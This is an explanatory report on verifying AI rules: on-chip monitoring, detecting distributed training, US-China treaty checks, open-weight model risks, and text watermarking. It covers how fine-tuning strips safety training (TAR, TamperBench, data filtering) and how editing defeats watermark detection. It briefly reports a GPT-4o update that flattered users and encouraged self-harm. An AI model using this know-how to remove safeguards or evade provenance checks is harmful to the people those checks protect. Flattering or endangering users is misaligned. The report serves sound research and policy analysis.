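- Another would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which stops part of it when a permitted amount of use runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.
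- The most ambitious is a "guarantee processor", a second processor sealed in the same tamper-proof case as the AI chip. It would monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip, count operations and record hashes of the training data. If somebody opened the case, it would erase its secret keys and could disable the chip permanently.

A guarantee processor could even help prove that a computation did not happen. If it showed that 98 percent of a cluster's capacity over a month went to approved work, only 2 percent would be left for anything secret. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that strong physical security could take several years. Nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip down.

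Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms, including these, on a scale from deployable to speculative. (This is a different list from his 20 mechanisms for governing models in use.) Some of the ratings are:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Billing records, workload classification with a cooperative operator, rough power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, locating chips with software |
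| Needs research and development | On-chip metering, proof of training, attestation of AI workloads, guarantee processors |
| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start until several parties approve them cryptographically |

The methods that would prove the most are the least developed. Ansari based his ratings on published work and tested nothing himself, so the ratings can repeat errors in that work. His rating for workload classification relied on the misread 95 percent figure, though Rahman and Tajdari's results now give that rating better support. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. A government that ordered them today would have to rely on inspections, records and external sensors into the 2030s.

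### Training spread across many sites

Some critics think all these checks will fail because developers will no longer need big data centres. Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over the world's computers. Reuel and colleagues listed how to identify decentralised training as an open question.

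Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections, by having the computers exchange results much less often than usual. In one run, INTELLECT-1, they did so once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per weight, a full update to a 10-billion-weight model is 20 gigabytes. Sending that every second takes a connection of 160 gigabits a second, which is normal only inside a data centre, but sending it every 38 minutes takes about 70 megabits a second, which many homes have.

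These runs used far less computation than the largest ones. Even if a 10-billion-weight model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, as many as the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, training would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold and about 1/550 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Decentralised runs may have grown since Ansari's review, but they would have to grow enormously to match the largest runs.

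Splitting a training run across sites also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. A developer who wants to reach 10^26 FLOP in five months still needs about 10,000 H100s. Spread over 100 sites, they would draw only about 0.1 MW at each, too little to be noticed in satellite images or by an electricity company. But somebody has to buy or rent the chips, and the sellers and cloud providers will have records. The chips within each site will usually still work in step, so a classifier or a nearby meter could recognise the training.

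If a developer split a training run among cloud providers, regulators could no longer see the whole run in one place. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could have been split into 58 pieces of 10^22 each. A provider that saw only one piece would have no reason to report it. To detect the full run, providers would have to share information about their customers, which raises privacy problems and works only if customers cannot conceal their identities by using different names.

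The objection is therefore strongest against rules that cover fairly small models, which a group could already train this way. It is weaker for now against rules for the largest models, but Ansari thinks that if decentralised training keeps improving, training runs for those models could also become hard to detect within a decade. The on-chip mechanisms would take almost that long to develop and spread.

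## Could rival governments verify an AI agreement?

A government can demand records from a company on its own territory, send inspectors, and fine the company if it refuses. It has no such power over another government, which might even help its companies hide what they are doing. Some American politicians give this as a reason not to restrict AI at home. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who wondered whether China would pause too when an interviewer asked him about pausing dangerous AI development.

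*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back. This confidence matters more when the agreement is more ambitious. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and some kinds of research. They call verification a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust each other.

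### The case that nobody could check

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, argues against such agreements. He accepts that governments can and already do regulate how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, but he objects to rules on the development of more capable models. He argues that no single jurisdiction controls enough of that development to set limits, because researchers publish the methods, anyone can buy or rent computing power, and institutions in dozens of countries are working on the technology.

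Koonin compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country that wants a bomb needs enrichment plants or reactors, which satellites can photograph, and uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. He sees nothing comparable in AI. Anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, and he thinks an outsider could not distinguish training a 70-billion-weight model on rented chips from running a weather forecast.

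Koonin also expects governments to cheat. AI brings military and economic power, and states have often failed to keep easier promises, such as targets for cutting greenhouse gases. He predicts that open societies would comply visibly while authoritarian ones treated compliance as optional. Voters might not support restraint for long either, because holding back AI, unlike giving up nuclear weapons, could mean losing better cancer diagnosis and faster drug development.

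His argument about motives is stronger than his argument about detection. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could usually distinguish AI training from other work, including scientific computing, provided nobody had falsified the readings from the chips. A 70-billion-weight model is also far from the frontier, since training one on 15 trillion tokens takes about one-eightieth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The largest runs need tens of thousands of chips, and production of those chips depends on a few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the chips themselves.

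Koonin's case grows stronger over time, however, because reaching a given ability takes fewer and fewer chips. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that an agreement probably could not hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest models while countries prepare defences against them.

### A plan for difficult conditions

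In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across many small data centres at little extra cost, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty has to cover secret AI work by armies and intelligence agencies.

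They then judged how well states could verify several kinds of agreement:

| Kind of agreement | Example | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Telling another state about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Working towards a common international goal | Yes | Yes |
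| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an AI emergency | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Rules on how developers train and run models | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limit on transfers is that the sender has to tolerate the risk that the receiver will misuse what it gets.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, although some would require major investment in equipment. They also conclude that detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices would be the hardest to verify, and that research and policy work now can make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify. The row on data centres matters most for Koonin's argument, and Harack and colleagues agree with Koonin that nobody can verify such rules today.

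The plan for changing this works roughly as follows:

1. Equipment in country A's data centres records a short code for the data, programs and models that the chips handle. Like the hashes in Shavit's scheme, the codes reveal nothing about the files themselves.
2. The two countries build and guard a neutral data centre together. Country A sends it the full files in encrypted form, and the neutral centre checks that they match the codes.
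3. Country B sends its own secret tests, which run on A's files inside the neutral centre.
4. Only the result leaves, such as whether A has complied.

The codes could come from the chips' trusted execution environments or from new devices in the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. But they say the difficulty and cost of doing this at scale are largely unknown, and preparations would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few, before full verification. New features inside the chips would take longer.

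Smaller steps are possible sooner. An article in Lawfare argues that existing protected chips are probably enough to start with, and cites a trial involving the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But everyone in that trial wanted it to work, while a hostile government could physically attack the chips. The plan by Harack and colleagues therefore also requires inspections and continuous monitoring of the hardware.

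American, Chinese and other researchers have begun to work on the problem together. Their paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, 2026) discusses how to turn general safety goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections are an example of oversight, a cryptographic proof needs no inspector, and monitoring equipment in a data centre is infrastructure. Shih and colleagues caution that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

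Some Chinese experts are more confident that proof is possible. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of some statements, though the amount of computation required has been a serious obstacle for large models.

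### How much certainty a treaty needs

Governments have signed arms treaties without being certain that they could catch every violation. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The next year George Shultz, the US secretary of state, testified about the agreement, in a passage quoted by Harack and colleagues: "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He supported the treaty because he thought its several layers of checks would work well enough.

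Arms negotiators call verification adequate if it would reveal a militarily significant breach in time for the other side to respond. A country that hid one extra missile among hundreds would gain almost nothing, so a treaty could survive even if nobody found the missile.

A made-up example shows how little certainty may be needed. Suppose each country gains 3 points a year if both hold back on AI, 1 if both race, and 5 if it cheats while the other holds back. Each country values a point next year at 0.9 of a point now, so holding back forever is worth 30 points and racing forever is worth 10. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability q each year, after which both countries race. The value of cheating, V, is then

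V = 5 + 0.9 × (10q + (1 − q)V)

This falls below 30 once q is above about 11 percent. With these numbers, cheating is not worthwhile even if inspectors miss a continuing violation in most years. The result changes if a few years of undetected cheating would give one side a permanent lead, as many governments fear with AI. Inspectors would then have to catch the violation before the lead became permanent.

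Some violations would also be short enough to fit between inspections. Inspectors who came every month and had a 50 percent chance of noticing a training run each time would miss a five-month run on 10,000 H100 chips only about 3 percent of the time. But 100,000 of the same chips could do the same work in about two weeks. A treaty that limited training runs would therefore need continuous monitoring of the largest clusters.

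### Combining imperfect checks

Several unreliable checks can make a reliable system if they fail for different reasons. Suppose inspectors use four independent checks, each of which misses half of all violations. The share that all four miss is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6 percent. Harack and colleagues give a similar calculation for two checks, and they also stress that it works only if the checks are independent.

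In practice, one trick may defeat several checks at once. Nobody can put a power meter in a data centre that they don't know about, or interview its staff. Suppose a share c of violations defeats all four checks in this way. The checks miss the other violations independently, each at a rate q, and each check still misses half of violations overall. Then c + (1 − c)q = 0.5, and the share that all four miss is c + (1 − c)q^4:

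| Violations that defeat every check at once | Violations that all four checks miss |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 40% | 40% |

If 20 percent of violations can evade every check of a given kind, adding a fifth such check to an existing four lowers the share missed only from 22 to 21 percent. Inspectors would do better to look for whatever lets violations evade all of those checks, such as hidden data centres.

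Baker and colleagues list four things that inspectors must establish: that a country describes its declared work accurately, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so excellent checks on the first three are little use if it can easily build a hidden data centre.

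They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that monitor the network, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. A government could probably evade the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. The human layers could start sooner, so a treaty signed today would depend most on them. But a small and loyal team could defeat both interviews and whistleblower schemes, so those two are likely to fail together.

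More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of four independent checks has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 19 percent. A wrong accusation between nuclear powers could be dangerous, so Baker and colleagues suggest that a government first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand a pause at the site or impose penalties. Other researchers have paid less attention to this stage. *How to Catch a GPU* covers detection but not what should follow it, and does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

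### The nuclear test-ban debate

Governments had a similar argument about nuclear tests in the late 1950s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were considering a ban. Explosions in the open air spread radioactive dust that other countries could detect. Underground explosions were harder to identify, because they shook the ground much as a small earthquake does.

In September 1957, American scientists set off a nuclear bomb called Rainier in a tunnel in Nevada, releasing as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT. The following March, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that instruments had not detected the explosion more than 250 miles away. The journalist I. F. Stone learned from government seismologists that a station in Alaska, about 2,300 miles away, had recorded it. The commission had to correct its statement.

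The sceptics also had better arguments. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 land stations, plus some ships, to monitor explosions as small as about 5 kilotons. New American tests that autumn suggested that the network would work as well as hoped only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker.

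The governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, so their 1963 treaty left out underground nuclear tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were easier to detect.

Meanwhile, the United States paid for a large research programme and equipped about 120 seismic stations around the world. Seismologists learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing the waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface. The surface waves are usually stronger, relative to the others, in earthquakes. In 1966 American scientists tested Latter's idea in a salt cavity in Mississippi. The cavity muffled the explosion by a factor of about 70, not 300.

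When North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb, in 2006, more than 20 seismic stations in a partly complete international network detected the explosion, although its yield was below one kiloton. Much smaller explosions could still escape notice. Detection did not stop North Korea, which tested five more bombs by 2017.

This history supports both sides of the AI debate. Officials said an explosion could not be detected beyond 250 miles, although instruments had already detected it much farther away, and research greatly improved detection. But some early optimism was also wrong, and the improvements took decades. Governments banned what they could already monitor rather than wait for a perfect system.

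### Copies and secrets

To verify an AI treaty, rival governments would probably need inspections and equipment on each other's territory from the start. Until the 1987 missile treaty, they had verified their agreements on nuclear weapons without the other side's help. Seismic waves reveal a nuclear test from abroad, but computation leaves no comparable signal. Although satellites can find a large data centre, Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot reliably verify rules on computing from a distance.

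Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. A country could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a disk elsewhere. Harack and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to prove that no copy existed. They therefore focus more on how states create models, which takes many chips, than on what states do with the models afterwards.

Inspections could also expose secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might learn the trade secrets of biotechnology companies. AI data centres hold valuable models and sometimes military work. Even a test inside the neutral data centre could leak useful information. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which reveals a weakness that an enemy could exploit.

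If automatic tests gave an unclear result, human experts could examine the files and report only whether the country had complied. But the experts would remember what they had seen, so Harack and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases the experts might have to live and work in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations.

Data centres have an advantage over weapons factories because a visitor can count the machines without learning the secrets inside them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing beside a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Governments could make visits easier to accept by keeping AI chips away from secret military equipment.

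Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control before working on the six layers, was fairly optimistic about these problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes his view that suitable preparations could make AI verification no harder than the successful checks used in nuclear arms control, but the two governments have not yet made those preparations.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

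After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue with the United States on AI, but Washington had not issued a matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, the two countries discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Later that month, the presidents agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the same summit, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

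Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' headline the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests that they remained far apart.

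The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

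A promise about military decisions is especially hard to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. Koonin nevertheless thinks autonomous weapons are among the few subjects on which a narrow agreement might be verifiable, because the potential harm is severe and the benefits are limited. Those are good reasons for governments to want a ban, but they do not help an inspector detect a violation. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

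Large data centres offer better prospects for verification, and some people in the industry want governments to start preparing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. By early December, neither the US nor China had published any terms for verifying the guardrails or the promise of human control.

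## Can rules reach models whose weights are public?

Inspectors could hardly prove that a government had kept no secret copy of a forbidden model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so nobody can collect all the copies. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers such as Z.AI and Moonshot, although OpenAI and Google have also published some.

The argument that rules cannot reach these models starts from the fact that weights are a file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The developer cannot delete other people's copies, and anyone with a copy can train it further to undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. A duty on the developer would therefore become ineffective on the day of release, and might never be effective if the developer is in a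 country whose government does not want the rule.

### "You cannot ban math"

Critics of regulation often say that governments cannot ban mathematics. *You Cannot Ban Math, Software, or Physics*, a 2026 essay, compares controls on AI with controls on encryption and 3D-printed guns, and argues that "a file on the internet cannot be unshared." Its main example is a US government order of June 12, 2026, that told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sixteen days later, Z.AI (Zhipu) reported that its latest model came close to Mythos at finding security bugs.

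The slogan is right about published files, and Koonin's point that no single jurisdiction controls AI development supports it. But a frontier model is more than mathematics. Making one takes thousands of chips and months of work by a company that regulators can locate and that usually has a business to lose. The American order also led Anthropic to switch off the two closed models worldwide, because it could not reliably separate foreign users from the rest in real time.

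Z.AI's report also suggested a smaller gap between open-weight and closed models than later measurements did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in October the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### Duties that end at release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering it, which would make it harder to find, but existing copies would still work. A duty to repair faults would be nearly as weak as a duty to recall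 the model, because each user decides whether to install the corrected version.

A duty to monitor use depends on requests passing through the developer's own computers, where it can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. The developer cannot see what happens when the model runs on someone else's machine. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest indirect substitutes, such as studying how people abuse similar closed models and watching the altered versions that people post in public, but admit that these do not fully replace direct monitoring.

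A shutdown duty has the same limit, because a developer can switch off only the copies it runs itself. A legislature that wants such a duty has to confine it to those copies or, in effect, ban developers from publishing weights. It could enforce that ban against companies on its own territory, but a ban is much more drastic than requiring an off switch.

### Duties that survive

Before release, the developer controls every copy, so a regulator can demand the same tests as for a closed model. But an open-weight model is harder to test adequately, because its developer can't count on filters and account checks to reduce the risk as a closed model's developer can. The developer has to find out what a skilled and well-funded group could get out of the weights after removing every safeguard. If even one such group succeeds, it can publish the altered model for people with no skill to use.

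Testers can estimate this by tampering with the model themselves, but few developers report doing so. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of such a test before release. Tse and colleagues also want stricter thresholds for open-weight models, because nobody can correct a mistake after release. If users discover a dangerous new technique, the developer of a closed model can restrict access, but the developer of an open one can only warn people.

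Staged release gives the developer some chance to find mistakes before the weights are public. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI staff helped write the framework, so this is the company's account of its own conduct, but it shows that a developer can delay publishing weights and still release them.

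A law can also order hosting platforms to take models down. Most people find open-weight models on a few websites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope. Identifying which models to remove is difficult. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of text models to disable their safeguards, and that Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break its rules. Uploaded altered versions also tend to omit the original licence's restrictions on use. Researchers can now tell from the weights alone which model another was derived from, which could help platforms find altered copies. An expert could still share the file privately, so removal mainly hinders people who rely on altered versions made by others.

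The largest models are also harder to run than to store. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the 810-gigabyte model uncompressed takes at least eleven chips. Few people own that many, so most would have to rent them from a cloud company, which can check its customers.

Duties on businesses that use a model are the easiest to enforce after its weights are released. A bank that denies a loan must give the borrower specific reasons whether it rents a closed model or runs an open one on its own computers, and the regulator can find the bank. A business that fine-tunes a model may need to repeat the safety tests, because even harmless training data can accidentally weaken the model's safeguards. These duties do not reach a criminal who runs a small model at home.

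### Safeguards meant to last

Regulators would have less to worry about if developers could build safeguards that users cannot remove. Ordinary safety training does not qualify, since a short period of further training undoes it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to fix this by rehearsing the attack. Their method, called TAR, starts from a model that already has a safeguard. In each round the software simulates somebody fine-tuning the model to recover dangerous knowledge, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this 750 times, each time trying to reduce

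a × L_TR(attack(θ)) + b × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still useless for the dangerous subject, L_retain is low when the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities, and a and b set the balance between the two. In early attempts, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the model so that its predictions about dangerous text were as uncertain as possible after the attack.

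They tested the method on a small Meta model, Llama 3 8B, with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 percent. The last column is an average over 26 attacks:

| Version | General knowledge | Biosecurity questions before tampering | Biosecurity questions after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU, an earlier method | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

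TAR kept most of the dangerous knowledge inaccessible, but the model's general knowledge score fell by more than 12 points. TAR was also weaker against some kinds of attack that differed from those simulated in training.

Later tests by two other research groups found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Casper and colleagues also noticed that inventors of such defences often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best last for several hundred when other people attack them.

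*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test. On a scale from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing help with a harmful request, every model scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack. Five of the models had extra defences. One defence, TAR, lowered that score by 0.12, but the model using it scored only about 18 percent on the general test before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the undefended version. Most of the models were small, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were just as easy to alter.

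Hossain and colleagues tested whether models still refuse harmful requests. They did not test defences that leave a model with nothing dangerous to tell.

### Models that never learned

O'Brien and colleagues removed worrying material about biological threats before training began, because a model that was never trained on a subject has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. Their software first searched each document for terms on a list associated with such threats. In the fuller version of the filter, documents with at least two of these terms went to a small AI classifier, which checked whether the content was really worrying. More than 90 percent of the documents had fewer than two terms and needed no further check, so the filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

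The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models performed much worse on questions about biological threats and as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The effect of filtering lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary text quickly undid the rival defences but not the effect of filtering.

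These results are more encouraging than TAR's, but they have several limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in front of it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. A second defence, which scrambles the network's processing of dangerous text, blocked this until the attacker also fine-tuned the model.
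- The models were small. By the usual formula, training one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than one four-hundredth of the EU's threshold. OpenAI filtered the data for the much larger gpt-oss, and its own test found the filtering ineffective.
- The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined group could afford to go on for much longer.
- Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science. It works less well for general tendencies such as rudeness, and nobody knows whether it can separate attacking computers from defending them, which take much the same knowledge.

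The multiple-choice questions were also only a stand-in for real danger. On the original set, a model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, and O'Brien and colleagues discarded many questions that models could guess. Stephen Casper co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench* and the survey of open problems, so they are not three independent sources for the view that filtering is promising and later defences are weak. A regulator could reasonably ask developers to filter their data, but could not yet treat a filtered model as safe to release.

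### How much time a rule on closed models buys

If a government restricts only closed models, people can get the same ability once somebody publishes an open-weight model that has it. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long such a rule works.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January on its general capability index, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Tests of particular skills show longer lags. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI found about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months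 on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to the public tests.

A restriction on closed models therefore delays wider access to their capabilities by between four and ten months. That can be enough time to repair software before attackers get a powerful bug-finding model, but it is far too little to rebuild defences against biological weapons. Persuading or requiring the few developers of leading open-weight models to test before release would lengthen the delay, so it matters a great deal whether the law covers them.

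### How the law treats open-weight models

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence from preparing some of the technical documentation that others must. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties whether or not the weights are public. The required tests are as feasible for an open model as for a closed one, but reporting serious incidents is harder because the developer has to learn of them from other people.

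The Act's compute threshold may miss many of these models. Epoch AI estimates that five prominent open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about half the threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, although GPT-5 probably took about eleven times as much computation to train. To cover such a model, the Commission would have to designate it individually.

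Most people who alter a model escape the Act's duties for model providers because they use no more than a third of the original training compute. Even the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone alters an open-weight model and does harm with it.

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, and a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. But all five of Epoch AI's training compute estimates are less than a tenth of the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold.

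## Can developers label AI output, disclose training data and delete what a model has learned?

Developers have little control over a model once its weights are public. They have also called some duties unworkable for models they still control, including labeling a model's output as AI-generated, disclosing what it was trained on, and deleting what it has learned about a particular person.

The argument about marking AI output has changed most. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared the leading companies in November 2025. Google already put an invisible mark in text from its Gemini models. OpenAI had developed a method but had not released it, because people could defeat it by rewriting the text and because it might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. The institute found no text marking at Anthropic. Within a year, OpenAI and Anthropic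 had both started marking text because EU law now requires it.

### How a text watermark works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark uses this random pick. In one early scheme, called KGW after its inventors, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to sort the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The sorting changes at every step, so readers don't notice the bias.

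A detector that has the key repeats the sorting and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens in a passage are green, its score is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

About half the tokens in ordinary text are green, so it scores close to zero. A 200-token passage with 130 green tokens scores 4.2, which fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary passages of that length would reach by chance. A 20-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens scores only 1.3, and about 13 percent of ordinary passages of that length would score at least as high.

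Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a variant that does not favour any group of words. The key and the last few words replace the random number generator, so each word keeps its usual chance of selection. The detector checks whether the words match the choices the key would have produced. When the model has no real choice of next word, as after "2 + 2 =", that word adds no evidence of the watermark. Computer code, short factual answers and human text that Claude has only proofread therefore carry less of the watermark.

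Anthropic's method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024. Google compared users' ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in the "non-distorting" mode, according to Nature Asia. The extra computation was negligible. This was good evidence that watermarking text was practical for a large company and would not annoy its users, but users' ratings don't measure whether the mark survives editing.

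Watermarking text by influencing a model's word choices reduces quality only in very short texts, according to Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking. She said this is why the code requires watermarks only above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports her comments as a reply to some critics, who still argued in August 2026 that such watermarking must make a model's writing worse.

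Signed metadata is a note attached to a file that records which program made the file, with a cryptographic signature that reveals any tampering. Most large companies use an open standard for it called C2PA. The signature is very hard to forge. But a screenshot removes the metadata, and uploading the file to a website can remove it too, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains. OpenAI therefore also puts a watermark in the pixels of its images. The watermark carries less information but is more likely to survive. Text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it can have only a watermark.

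### What happens when somebody edits the text

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's watermark detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent. Changing a quarter of the words lowers the detection rate to 17 percent.

A simple calculation shows why moderate editing makes detection so much harder. Suppose each word choice depends on the key and the two previous words. If somebody changes a quarter of the words at random, three consecutive words all survive only 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 42 percent of the time, and the average score falls in proportion. If scores follow a bell curve, that alone would reduce an 80 percent detection rate to about 16 percent. This is close to OpenAI's figure, though its system may differ in detail.

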